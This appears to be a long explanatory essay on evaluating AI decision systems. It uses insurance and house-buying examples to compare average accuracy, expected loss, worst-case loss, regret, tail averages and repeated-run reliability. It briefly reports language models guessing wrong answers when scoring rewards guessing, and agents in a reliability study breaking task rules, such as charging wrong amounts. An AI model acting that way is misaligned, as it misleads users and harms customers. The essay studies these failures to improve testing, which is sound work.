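# Evaluating AI decision systems: average accuracy, worst-case loss and adversarial testing

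## What average accuracy measures and what it assumes

An AI decision system takes actions that have consequences, such as setting a price, approving an insurance claim, buying a share or making an offer in a negotiation. A system that only makes predictions is not a decision system, but it becomes part of one when somebody uses its predictions to choose actions. Decision systems mostly act under uncertainty. When a claim comes in, nobody knows for sure whether it is honest, and the insurer may find out only after paying it. Testing such a system means estimating, before it handles real money, how well its choices are likely to turn out.

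A decision system's policy is the rule it uses to turn what it observes into an action. "Pay every claim under 500 and send the rest to an adjuster" is a policy, and so is a neural network trained on ten years of claims files. The loss of an action is how bad its result is, given what turns out to be true, measured in money or another stated unit. Many decisions also involve a counterparty, which is a person, firm or program on the other side with its own interests, such as a claimant, buyer or rival trader.

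The usual way to test a decision system is to run it on a sample of past cases with known answers and calculate the share it gets right. This share is called average accuracy, or sample accuracy. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to review how researchers score systems that answer yes or no, covering 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure at ICML, a general machine-learning conference, and at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability, with a share of more than half at both.

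### Good decisions and lucky outcomes

Labelling past decisions by their outcomes can misrepresent how good the decisions were. Helzner (2026), in *Evaluating AI Decisions Under Uncertainty*, gives the example of claims triage, where a system must either send a claim through ordinary handling or escalate it to a specialist. A claim that looks routine on all the evidence can still turn into a lawsuit that nobody could have foreseen, while a claim sent to the wrong desk can settle quietly. If testers label each decision by how the claim ended, they will count the sound decision to handle the first claim routinely as an error and the mistake on the second as correct.

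To judge the decision itself, one has to go back to what was knowable at the time. The standard tool is expected loss, the loss averaged over cases, each weighted by its probability. For a single action:

expected loss = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome × loss of the action in that outcome)

Suppose that paying a fraudulent claim costs an insurer 5,000 and that holding an honest one for review costs 100 in staff time and goodwill. Paying an honest claim or holding a fraudulent one costs nothing. If a claim has a 1% chance of being fraudulent, paying it has an expected loss of 0.01 × 5,000 = 50, and holding it has an expected loss of 0.99 × 100 = 99. The insurer should therefore pay, and that decision was right even if the claim later proves fraudulent.

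Testers can't observe the true probabilities in a real sample, so they estimate a policy's expected loss by averaging its losses on the test cases. The main reason to average, for both accuracy and loss, is that good and bad luck largely cancel over enough cases.

### When accuracy and loss disagree

Suppose now that the insurer receives 1,000 claims, of which 10 are fraudulent. A policy of approving every claim handles 990 claims correctly, so it is 99% accurate, but it loses 10 × 5,000 = 50,000. A second policy screens the claims, but misses one fraud and delays 49 honest claims. With 50 errors, it is only 95% accurate. It loses 5,000 for the missed fraud and 4,900 for the delays, or 9,900 in all, which is about 40,000 less than the more accurate policy loses.

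The reversal happens because accuracy gives every error the same weight. Flores and colleagues give the exact relation between accuracy and expected loss, R, when costs are scaled so that a false alarm costs c and a missed case costs 1 − c. If c is one half, accuracy equals 1 − 2R, so accuracy and loss rank systems the same way. For any other c, the two rankings can differ. The insurer's c is 100/5,100, or about 0.02.

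The insurer can use the same fraction to decide when to hold a claim. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general rule of choosing the answer with the lowest expected cost, given the probabilities. With the insurer's figures, that means holding any claim whose chance of fraud exceeds about 2%, whereas a system built to maximise accuracy would hold a claim only above 50%. The rule also allows a check that needs no labels, of the kind Helzner recommends alongside accuracy. If a fraud would cost 10,000 instead of 5,000, the system should start holding claims at about 1%. Testers can change only the amount on a file and see whether the decision moves in the right direction.

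Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers*, argue that a policy like approve-everything does badly because its errors have unequal costs, not because it ignores the rare class. In their example, 20 cases in 100 are positive, and a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm. A classifier that always answers "no" is 80% accurate and costs 20 × 9 = 180 units. Another classifier finds 15 of the 20 positives but raises 30 false alarms. It is only 65% accurate, but it costs 5 × 9 + 30 = 75 units. If misses and false alarms cost the same, always answering "no" would be the better choice, because it makes 20 errors and the other classifier makes 35.

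Lombardo and colleagues propose a weighted accuracy that keeps the convenience of a percentage but weights each case by the cost of an error on it. If every error of a given type costs the same, a classifier with a higher weighted accuracy always has a lower total cost. In their example, the weighted accuracies are about 30% and 71%. For the insurer, approving everything scores 66% and the screen scores 93%.

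Calculating loss requires cost figures, unlike calculating accuracy, and this is a fair objection to using loss. Lombardo and colleagues concede that unit costs can be hard to estimate and often vary from case to case. But a tester rarely needs precise figures. The insurer's screen catches nine frauds and causes 49 delays, so it comes out ahead whenever a paid fraud costs more than about 5.4 times as much as a delay. The insurer estimates that a paid fraud costs 50 times as much, so the ranking would hold even if that estimate were nine times too high.

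A lower loss can also be a hard sell. *Soft Methodology for Cost-and-error Sensitive Classification*, a paper from 2017, *Soft Methodology for Cost-and-error Sensitive Classification* (2017)

One paper reports that ordinary classifiers tend to have lower error rates but higher expected costs than cost-sensitive ones, and that the high error rates of cost-sensitive classifiers limit their use in practice. A manager who sees fifty mistakes instead of ten may well object, even if the fifty cost less in total.

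Many decision systems can also pass a case to a person. Accuracy normally counts that as a failure, so a system that guesses will outscore one that admits doubt. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about language models, the systems behind chatbots. Its example comes from SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the figures. The model o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined to answer 52%. The older model is two percentage points more accurate, but it would score lower if each wrong answer deducted even a twentieth of the credit given for a correct one.

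Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and declining earns nothing, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3 points, that threshold is 75%.

Newer models show the same reversal, though its size varies. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a test of 6,000 factual questions, reports accuracy alongside a score that rises with right answers, falls with wrong ones and is unaffected by refusals. In September 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 led on accuracy with 67%, but GPT-6 Astra narrowly led on the penalised score, by 44 to 43. The gap was wider in April, when GPT-5.5 ranked first on accuracy but third on the penalised score, with 20 against 33 for the leader, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

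### The case for the average

All of these corrections replace accuracy with another average, the average loss. There is a strong case for relying on average loss, starting with the laws of large numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that if someone repeats the same gamble many times and the trials are independent, the average result per trial is overwhelmingly likely to be close to the expected value. So over many small, independent decisions, total loss will very likely be roughly the number of decisions times the expected loss.

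Average loss predicts an insurer's total loss more accurately as the number of claims grows. The insurer's screen loses 9.90 per claim on average, but most claims cost nothing and a few cost 5,000. If the claims are independent, the total for 1,000 of them will be around 9,900, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) of about 5,000. That is about half the total, so the average is a rough guide at best. For 100,000 claims, the total will be around 990,000 with a standard deviation of about 50,000, or 5%, so the average is a good guide to the insurer's yearly bill at that volume.

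The average also shows how much caution costs. A decision policy that gives up 1 per claim to make rare losses smaller gives up 100,000 over those 100,000 claims, and the insurer gets very little for that money if no rare loss could have hurt it much.

Expected utility theory gives a separate argument for minimising expected loss. The theory holds that one should choose the act with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number for how strongly somebody prefers an outcome. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1944 that anyone whose preferences among gambles obey certain axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility. If rationality requires obeying those axioms, one should maximise expected utility even in a decision made only once. This is the same as minimising expected loss when loss is defined as negative utility.

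Philosophers dispute whether the axioms of expected utility theory are requirements of rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility as the prevailing theory and lists four challenges to it: infinite value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. A more pressing problem for tests of AI systems is that testers nearly always measure loss in money, which is not the same as utility. Bernoulli illustrated the difference in 1738 with a lottery ticket that offers an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. The ticket is worth 10,000 ducats on average, so it is sensible for a rich man to pay 9,000 for it, but not for a pauper to do the same.

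### Four assumptions behind it

An average test result, measured in money, can settle whether to deploy a system only if no single loss would be ruinous and the cases do not depend on the policy. The test sample must also not have been selected for its result or contaminated by later information, and deployment must resemble the test in scale and conditions.

The risk of ruin matters because a company that goes bankrupt never receives the long-run average. Suppose an insurer with reserves of 1 million adopts a new policy that saves 10 per claim but carries a one-in-a-million chance, on each claim, of a 5 million loss. The rare loss costs 5 per claim in expectation, so the new policy looks 5 per claim better than the old one. Over 100,000 claims, however, it has nearly a one-in-ten chance of bankrupting the company. Small losses can also bankrupt the insurer if they arrive together. If one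 style of forged invoice gets past the screen 200 times in a week, the insurer loses 1 million. The long-run argument fails in this case because it assumes that losses are independent. Tail measures, which cover only the worst outcomes, are designed for situations like these.

A test on recorded claims also holds those claims fixed, whichever policy the testers try. In decision theory, this is the assumption that the probability of a state of the world doesn't depend on the act one chooses. The assumption holds for carrying an umbrella, which doesn't affect the weather, but it fails for the approve-everything policy because the 10 frauds in 1,000 claims date from a time when adjusters were checking. Once people learn that the insurer pays every claim, the number of frauds will rise. If it reaches 100 in 1,000, the policy that lost 50,000 in the test will lose 500,000. Counterparties who respond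 in this way can make the test average useless as a forecast, even if every figure in it was correct when recorded.

The sample can also mislead in less obvious ways. If an analyst tries twenty versions of a system on the same claims and reports the best score, that score reflects luck as well as skill, which is a form of overfitting. Leakage, meaning information from after the moment of decision that reaches the system under test, can also inflate the score. A claims file might contain an investigator's note from a month after the payment, and a system that reads the note will do well on the test but not on new claims, which have no such note. The labels can be unreliable too. Helzner points out that a label may record only one reviewer's opinion. Undetected fraud is recorded as honest business, so a policy of paying every claim is credited with a correct decision each time it pays one of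 these fraudulent claims.

Average accuracy also assumes that the test data match the cases seen in deployment. If the fraud rate falls from 10 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000 and the screen's error rates stay the same, approving everything loses 5,000 per 1,000 claims, while the screen loses about 5,450, nearly all of it from delays to honest customers. The ranking has flipped back even though the screen itself has not changed. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) offers a partial remedy, which is to measure the error rates for each class on the existing test data, then weight them by the class shares expected in practice. This works as long as only the shares have changed, but not if the frauds themselves are of a new kind.

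The test and the deployment also need to match in scale. The screen holds 58 claims in every 1,000, and a small team can review 58 claims in a week. If the insurer screens 100,000 claims instead of 1,000, 5,800 will join the queue, and a delay will no longer cost 100. A pilot, a limited live deployment, may be too small to reveal this. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, treat evidence about a system as valid only while its operating conditions stay materially the same, and say that changing the model, prompt or a tool requires a new test of whatever the change affects.

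Many ordinary systems come close enough to meeting all four conditions. One example is a machine that reads handwritten addresses on 200,000 letters a night and sends each letter to a bin or, when the writing is too poor, to a clerk. If a clerk costs 0.05 per letter, a misrouted letter costs 0.60 for its second trip, and the machine refers 3% of letters and misroutes 0.5%, its average loss is 0.0045 per letter, or 900 a night, with a standard deviation of about 20. A single error normally does no worse than make one letter late. The senders want the machine to succeed, and they don't change their handwriting when the post office changes its software. The operator can check a random sample of last week's post by hand and run the machine on much the same post next week, though the Christmas rush would need its own sample. An operator can therefore choose between two such machines by average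 loss alone.

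## Worst-case loss, tail averages and regret

A post office can choose a sorting machine by its average loss because a misrouted letter costs only 0.60. An insurer can't safely do the same if a fraud ring may one day learn to get forged claims past its screening system. Weeks of successful fraud can be too rare to move the average much and still bankrupt the company. Testers have several ways to measure how a system performs when things go badly, and these measures can rank the same systems differently.

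### Worst-case loss

Suppose the insurer is choosing between three screening systems and has tested each of them in ordinary weeks and in weeks when a ring submits forged claims. System A loses 2 (in thousands) in an average ordinary week and 60 in an average attacked week. System B loses 5 and 20, and system C loses 12 and 15. If p is the probability that a week is an attacked one, the expected weekly losses are:

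- A: 2 + 58p
- B: 5 + 15p
- C: 12 + 3p

A has the lowest expected loss when p is below 3/43 (about 7%), B when p is between 3/43 and 7/12 (about 58%), and C when p is above 7/12. But the insurer may not know p. Its records show how often rings attacked the old system, but rings may attack the new one more or less often.

The insurer can calculate a worst-case loss without knowing p:

worst-case loss = the largest, over a stated set of conditions, of the expected loss in each condition

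The worst-case losses here are 60 for A, 20 for B and 15 for C. The minimax rule is to choose the system with the smallest worst-case loss, which is C. This calculation still includes an average, since A loses 60 in a typical attacked week and could lose more in a particular one.

The rule goes back to Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, treated statistics as a matter of choosing actions when one knows only that the true probability distribution, F, belongs to some class. He wrote r(F, δ) for the risk of using the decision rule δ when F is true, meaning its expected loss plus the expected cost of collecting the data. A rule δ₀ is minimax if, for every other rule δ:

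max over F of r(F, δ₀) ≤ max over F of r(F, δ)

The idea was older than the book. It is in the title of a paper by Wald (1945), *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk*, and a biographical article hosted by the University of St Andrews traces it to his first paper on the decision problem. The article adds that people disagree about how much Wald owed to John von Neumann's 1928 work on games. The link is close in any case, because Wald showed that one can read a decision problem as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. (Exploitability, or how much a best-responding opponent can gain from a policy, applies the same idea to games with a real opponent.)

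Wald called minimax a reasonable solution, in general, when the probabilities of the different distributions don't exist or the experimenter doesn't know them. He also proved that, under fairly weak conditions, a minimax rule minimises average loss under the "least favourable" probabilities, the ones that make the lowest achievable average loss as high as possible. For the insurer, the least favourable probability of attack is 100%, so choosing C is what it would do if it expected an attack every week.

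If that assumption is wrong and a ring attacks in one week out of 50, C loses 603 over the 50 weeks, compared with 265 for B and 158 for A.

### Regret

C's poor showing in ordinary weeks has no effect on its worst-case loss. A measure that does take it into account is regret, which compares each system with the best one available under the same conditions:

regret = the system's loss in a condition − the lowest loss any available system has in that condition

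System A has the lowest loss in ordinary weeks, at 2, and system C has the lowest in attacked weeks, at 15.

| System | Loss, ordinary | Loss, attacked | Regret, ordinary | Regret, attacked | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 60 | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| B | 5 | 20 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 12 | 15 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The minimax regret rule is to choose the system with the smallest maximum regret, which is B. In any kind of week, an insurer that chose B could have done better by at most 5.

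The statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimising the largest regret because he thought the rule of minimising the largest loss was untenable. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published in 1954), he gives the example of a person deciding whether to use a ladder that may be defective. Throwing it away and buying another means a loss of 1 whether or not it is defective. Using it leads to an injury, counted as a loss of 10, if it is defective and a gain of 1 if it is sound. A person who minimises the largest loss will throw the ladder away, because that limits the loss to 1.

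Suppose somebody offers a free test of the ladder. Savage doesn't say how accurate the test is, so assume it is right 95% of the time. If the ladder is defective, a person who follows the test loses 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 on average. This is more than 1, so under plain minimax the person throws the ladder away without looking at the test. Under minimax regret, throwing it away has a largest regret of 2, because if the ladder is sound, the person has lost 1 and given up a gain of 1. Following the test has a largest regret of only 0.45, so the person uses it. Savage's argument implies that plain minimax can't be a good way of judging evidence if it makes good evidence worthless.

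Savage calls regret "loss" and Wald's loss "negative income". He avoided the word "regret" because he found it too charged with emotion. He had already used the idea in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), a review of Wald's book. In conversation, Wald credited Savage with inventing the regret version, but Savage thought that Wald had more than foreshadowed it. In the problems Wald considered typical, the best available action under each condition has zero loss in Wald's sense, so the two versions are the same.

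Under minimax regret, the choice between two systems can depend on a third that would not be chosen. Suppose a vendor offers the insurer a system D that loses 40 in ordinary weeks and 7 in attacked weeks. D's largest regret is 38, so the insurer won't choose it. But the best loss in attacked weeks is now 7 instead of 15, which raises B's largest regret to 13 and leaves C's at 10. The insurer should now switch from B to C, although neither system has changed. Savage lists the lack of a simple ordering among his objections to the minimax rule. A tester who reports regret therefore has to list the alternatives used to calculate it.

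### When nobody knows the probability

The economist John Harsanyi made the best-known objection to worst-case reasoning in a 1975 critique of John Rawls's theory of justice, *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (Maximin is minimax with gains in place of losses.) He imagined someone in New York choosing between a tedious, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means flying there, and the plane might crash. Since death is the worst possible outcome, a person who follows maximin must take the bad job, however safe the flight. Harsanyi thought it irrational to let a very unlikely event determine the choice regardless of its probability.

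The same criticism applies to minimax regret. Savage describes an even-money bet on whether internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Nobody in the early 1950s could calculate the probability of this, but most people would have been happy to bet against it. Under minimax regret, one should toss a coin to decide whether to take the bet.

These examples work because everybody has a fair idea of the odds, but an insurer facing a new kind of fraud may not. *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-unique Prior* (1989), by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, offers a way to handle such cases. One of its motivating examples, from Daniel Ellsberg, involves an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls and a second urn where the mix is unknown. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whichever colour wins, and no single probability for the second urn can explain that.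 Gilboa and Schmeidler weakened the usual axioms of expected utility to allow for this preference. They proved that a person who satisfies the weaker axioms acts as if she had a set of probabilities in mind and judged each option by its lowest expected utility over that set.

For losses, this means taking the highest expected loss over a range of probabilities. If the insurer is confident that the chance of an attacked week is between 1% and 5%, the highest expected losses are 4.9 for A, 5.75 for B and 12.15 for C, so it should choose A. If the range is 2% to 10%, they are 7.8, 6.5 and 12.3, so it should choose B. It should choose C once the top of the range is above about 58%, and a range that extends to 100% gives the same answer as Wald's rule. This largely answers Harsanyi, because a known small probability stays small in the calculation. But it doesn't explain how to choose the range,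 and a follower of Harsanyi can still insist that the insurer should use a single best guess.

The range can come from disagreement among the people who have to decide. Savage suggested that a group whose members hold different probabilities could choose the action that minimises the largest regret any member would expect from it. Say three managers put the chance of an attacked week at 2%, 30% and 70%. The largest regret any of them would expect is 2.1 with B, 8.9 with C and 28.5 with A, so B is an easy compromise. Savage also saw that this rule is flawed, because it gives an opinion the same weight whether one person or twenty hold it, and members can gain by misreporting what they believe.

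Savage found minimax regret most acceptable when its largest possible regret is small compared with the losses the alternatives could cause under conditions that common sense doesn't rule out. B fits that description well, since its largest regret is 5 and A's is 45. But Savage lost faith in the rule as a general principle, and in the preface to the 1972 edition he counted minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics. For the insurer too, minimax regret seems a sensible fallback when p could be almost anything, but a poor substitute for p when there is good evidence about it.

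### Stating the conditions

All of these rules depend on which conditions the tester includes. If the insurer includes every possible condition, it has to consider weeks in which every claim is a forgery that no system can detect. Any system that pays claims could then lose everything the insurer has, and minimax would favour a system that holds every claim for review. Wald took the class of possible distributions as given, so somebody has to specify it before doing the mathematics. Pan and colleagues likewise want the stated operating range of an AI system to include the adversarial conditions it should withstand.

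Adding a single condition can change the minimax choice. Suppose an insider might leak the rule that C uses to flag claims, and that in such a week A would lose 70, B 40 and C 90. These are now the worst-case losses, so the minimax choice moves from C to B. A report that C has "the best worst case" is of little use unless it also specifies the conditions covered, such as "against rings that submit up to 200 forged claims a week and can't see how the system scores them".

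Testers who work with accuracy use the same idea when they divide the test cases into groups:

worst-group accuracy = the lowest accuracy in any of the stated groups

The insurer's screen, which catches nine of ten frauds and delays 49 of 990 honest claims, is 90% accurate on frauds and 95% accurate on honest claims, so its worst-group accuracy is 90%. Approving every claim has a worst-group accuracy of 0%, because it misses every fraud, even though its overall accuracy is 99%. The screen's 90% figure depends on dividing the claims into frauds and honest claims. If 50 of the 1,000 claims are in Spanish and the screen gets 15 of those wrong, its accuracy on Spanish claims is 70%, which a tester would miss without grouping the claims by language.

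However, dividing the data more finely makes worst-group accuracy less reliable. If a system has a 5% error rate in every group and a tester splits 1,000 claims into 100 groups of ten, there is about a 69% chance that at least one group will contain three or more errors. Worst-group accuracy would then be 70% or lower by chance alone. It therefore helps to choose the groups in advance and keep them large enough to measure accuracy reliably.

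### Tail averages

Worst-case loss depends on a list of conditions. The tail average looks at individual cases instead, and takes the mean of the worst share of them. Finance calls it conditional value at risk, or CVaR. For the worst 5%:

tail average = sum of the largest 5% of losses ÷ number of cases in that 5%

System A′ loses 500 in one case out of 100 and nothing in the rest, while system B′ loses 6 every time. The mean losses are 5 and 6, so A′ looks slightly better. In 100 typical cases, the worst five losses for A′ are one of 500 and four of zero, which average 100. The worst five for B′ average 6. The 95th percentile would not show that A′ has the worse tail, because it is zero for A′.

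There is an equivalent formula that doesn't require sorting the cases, which R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev published in 2000. With L for the loss and s for the share:

tail average = min over t of [ t + (average of max(L − t, 0)) ÷ s ]

For A′ the minimum is at t = 0, which gives 0 + 5 ÷ 0.05 = 100 again. This form is useful both for testing a system and for training it to keep its tail average low.

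Evaluators choose the share s and should report it next to the result. When s is 100%, the tail average is the ordinary mean. As s shrinks, the tail average approaches the largest possible loss, and for A′ it reaches 500 at 1%. In this example the ranking isn't sensitive to s, since B′ comes out ahead at any share below about 83%.

A lower tail average isn't always worth a higher average loss. Over 10,000 independent cases, A′ will lose about 50,000, give or take 5,000, and B′ will lose exactly 60,000. A company that has that many cases and can absorb a loss of 500 should buy A′. The tail average matters if a single loss of 500 would do serious damage, or if the losses might occur together.

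Tail averages are also hard to estimate. A tester who runs A′ on 100 cases has a 37% chance of seeing no losses and reporting a tail average of zero, a 37% chance of seeing exactly one and reporting the correct figure, and a 26% chance of seeing two or more and reporting at least 200. Even if none of the 100 cases produces a loss, the true rate of large losses could be nearly 3% at the 95% confidence level, which would mean a tail average close to 300. Reducing the standard error to 10 takes about 10,000 cases. The mean of A′ is just as uncertain relative to its size, because the same rare losses determine both figures. For a system that also has many small losses, however, the mean uses every case, while the tail average uses only one in twenty.

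One way around this is to create rare cases instead of waiting for them. Pan and colleagues recommend accelerated testing, which engineers have long used on physical products. For an AI system, this can mean running many more tasks than normal, feeding in corrupted or hostile inputs, or making the surrounding software fail. The insurer could send 1,000 forged claims through each system in a day and learn a lot about what happens in an attack. To turn the results into a tail average for normal business, it would still have to weight them by how often such claims arrive, which requires estimating p.

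### Repeated runs and the reliability of agents

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that uses tools such as a web browser or a database to carry out a task in several steps. The same agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, even with identical instructions. A test that runs each task once can't detect this inconsistency.

Shunyu Yao and colleagues proposed a stricter measure, pass^k, in 2024 together with τ-bench, a test in which agents handle simulated customer-service requests. An agent gets credit for a task only if it succeeds on all k repeated runs, so its worst run determines the result. Two agents that both succeed 60% of the time can therefore score very differently. Suppose one always solves the same 60% of the tasks and always fails the others, while the second has a 60% chance of success on each run of every task. With k = 5, the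 first agent scores 60% and the second scores 0.6⁵, or about 8%. The older measure pass@k, which requires only one success in k attempts, reverses the ranking, with 60% for the first agent and 99% for the second.

Testers usually estimate pass^k by running each task n times and calculating what share of the possible sets of k runs contain only successes. If an agent succeeds on four of five runs, six of the ten possible pairs contain two successes, so its estimated pass^2 on that task is 60%. Pan and colleagues would also require that each success leave the records in the correct state, with no side effects. Because pass^k falls as k grows for any agent whose results vary from run to run, a score is hard to interpret unless k is reported with it.

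*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest study of this kind of reliability. The researchers, at Princeton University, tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which requires web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. Earlier work had found errors in the other 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks.

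They ran each task five times, with the models' randomness setting at zero where possible. They also reworded each task in five ways, injected tool errors with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as date formats and field names. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. A language model then judged whether the agent had broken any rules. They calculated twelve metrics from these results, each scaled so that 1 is the best score.

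| Dimension | Metric | What it is based on |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Action mix | Similarity of the kinds of action across runs |
| | Action order | Similarity of the sequence of actions across runs |
| | Resources | Variation in cost, time and calls across runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with injected errors ÷ normal accuracy |
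| | Environment | Accuracy after format changes ÷ normal accuracy |
| | Prompt | Accuracy on reworded tasks ÷ normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | Gap between stated confidence and success rate |
| | Discrimination | How often a success has higher confidence than a failure |
| | Brier score | Mean squared gap between confidence and result |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a violation |
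| | Harm severity | Average severity of the violations that occur |

The formula for outcome consistency is:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of successful runs on a task. Five successes out of five give a score of 1, and so do five failures, because the metric ignores whether the agent is any good. Four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Of the two agents with 60% accuracy, the one that always solves the same tasks would score 1. The other wouldn't score zero, because five tosses of even a fair coin sometimes all land the same way. A task with a true success rate of one half scores 0.2 on average over five runs. The published formula also corrects a mistake in an earlier preprint, so older figures for this metric may not match.

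For safety, Rabanser and colleagues multiply how often violations happen by how bad they are:

safety = 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of a violation)

A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1, and only the worst violation in each task counts. The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers leave safety out of this average and treat it as a separate hard constraint. They argue that violations are a tail phenomenon, and that averaging safety with the other scores could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the remaining 1%.

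That is a good reason, and it also applies to the safety score. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of its tasks scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99. So does an agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of its tasks. The average severity over the worst 1% of tasks would distinguish them, because it is 0.25 for the first agent and 1 for the second. The scale also treats one high-severity violation as equal to four low-severity ones, which is hard to accept if the high-severity one exposes customers' data. Pan and colleagues also multiply frequency by severity as a simple measure of risk, but warn that severity in AI agents is often heavy-tailed, with most failures harmless and a few catastrophic.

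The main result is that reliability improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of model releases. Overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for all the models. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models coped well with tool errors and format changes, but many did worse when the task was reworded.

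The newer models' stated confidence matched their success rates more closely, although on GAIA they got no better at telling which of their answers were wrong. The most recent leading models broke far fewer rules, and most of the remaining violations were of low or medium severity. The most common violation on τ-bench was getting an amount of money wrong, such as a charge or refund.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that never fails is also perfectly consistent, but current agents are far from that, so they don't assume that reliability will follow as accuracy improves. The other limits they acknowledge include using only two benchmarks, a single software setup for each, and a language model to judge safety. The small number of tasks matters most for the tail. Running 26 tasks five times gives 130 conversations, and even if these were independent, finding no violations in any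 of them would be compatible with a true violation rate of about 2%.

The study also covers only natural variation and incidental faults, not deliberate attacks. An error injected at random is as likely to hit a trivial step as an important one, but a dishonest customer who has learned which wording gets a refund approved will use it every time.

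## Counterparties who respond to the system

Hail damages roofs regardless of an insurer's rules, but a roofer who learns that the insurer pays every claim under 500 without checking can split a bill of 900 into two of 450. Their effects look much the same in a file of past claims but differ when the insurer changes its rules. If it lowers the limit to 300, the hail does as much damage as before, while the roofer sends four bills of 225.

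Unlike random noise, a counterparty like the roofer chooses whether to deal with the system and what to show it. Both choices depend on what the counterparty knows or guesses about the policy.

Most counterparties are self-interested. They want a good result for themselves, which often leaves room for the system to gain as well. If a homeowner would take 290,000 for a house that is worth 300,000 to the buyer, both sides can profit from the sale. A hostile counterparty wants the system to lose and may spend money just to cause a loss, whereas the roofer stops splitting bills when it no longer pays. For example, a rival company with no house to sell might pose as a homeowner to learn how the system sets its prices.

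A test of a house-buying system needs both ordinary homeowners and impostors. A system tested only on ordinary homeowners may reveal its pricing rule to anyone who asks enough questions, while one tuned only against impostors may refuse so many offers that it buys very few houses.

### Adverse selection

Suppose a company's system makes cash offers for houses. Its estimates are always off by 10,000, too high half the time and too low the other half, and it offers 6,000 less than its estimate. The offer is therefore 4,000 above the house's true value when the estimate is too high, and 16,000 below it when the estimate is too low. If sellers accept every offer, the company loses 4,000 on half its purchases and gains 16,000 on the rest, for an average gain of 6,000 per house.

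Now suppose that sellers know what their houses are worth and accept only offers at or above that value. They reject all the low offers and accept all the high ones, so the system loses 4,000 on every house it buys. A tester who checked the system's valuations against the true values would find the same error as before, and one who assumed that every seller accepts would forecast a profit of 6,000 per house.

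Economists call it adverse selection when the people who choose to deal are disproportionately those whose deals are bad for the other side. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) gives the classic account, using the example of used cars. Car quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times that. Owners know the quality of their own cars, but buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale. At a price of 1, only owners of cars with a quality of 1 or less will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody will pay 1 for it. The same happens at every other price, so no cars are sold, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

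The house-buying system has a slightly different problem because it prices each house separately. Sellers decide whether to accept based on its pricing errors rather than the quality of their houses. A bigger discount doesn't help if sellers insist on full value. With a discount of 10,000, the system breaks even on the houses it overvalues, and with a larger discount it buys nothing.

The business can work only if some sellers will accept less than full value, perhaps because they want a quick sale. If they would all accept 5,000 less, then with a discount of 15,000 the system can buy every house it overvalues and pay 5,000 less than each one is worth. That gain is a third of the 15,000 per house that a test would forecast if it counted every offer as accepted.

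Real sellers vary in how much they know. If a share q of them know their house's value and the rest accept any offer, then with the original discount of 6,000:

average profit per offer = 6,000 × (1 − q) − 4,000 × q/2 = 6,000 − 8,000q

The system makes money as long as fewer than 75% of sellers are informed. A tester who doesn't know the share of informed sellers, q, can at least report this break-even point.

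Competition can cause the same damage even when sellers know nothing about the value of their houses. Suppose a second company uses an equally accurate system with independent errors, and each seller takes the higher offer, tossing a coin if the offers are equal. Three-quarters of the houses each company buys are now ones it overvalued, and its average profit per house falls from 6,000 to 1,000. With three such companies, each loses an average of 1,500 per house. This effect is usually called the winner's curse.

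A company already trading can check its own records for both problems. Many owners who decline an offer later sell to someone else, often at a public price. If the system's estimates are about right on average for all the houses it valued but too high for the ones it bought, the company has a selection problem.

### The closure of Zillow Offers

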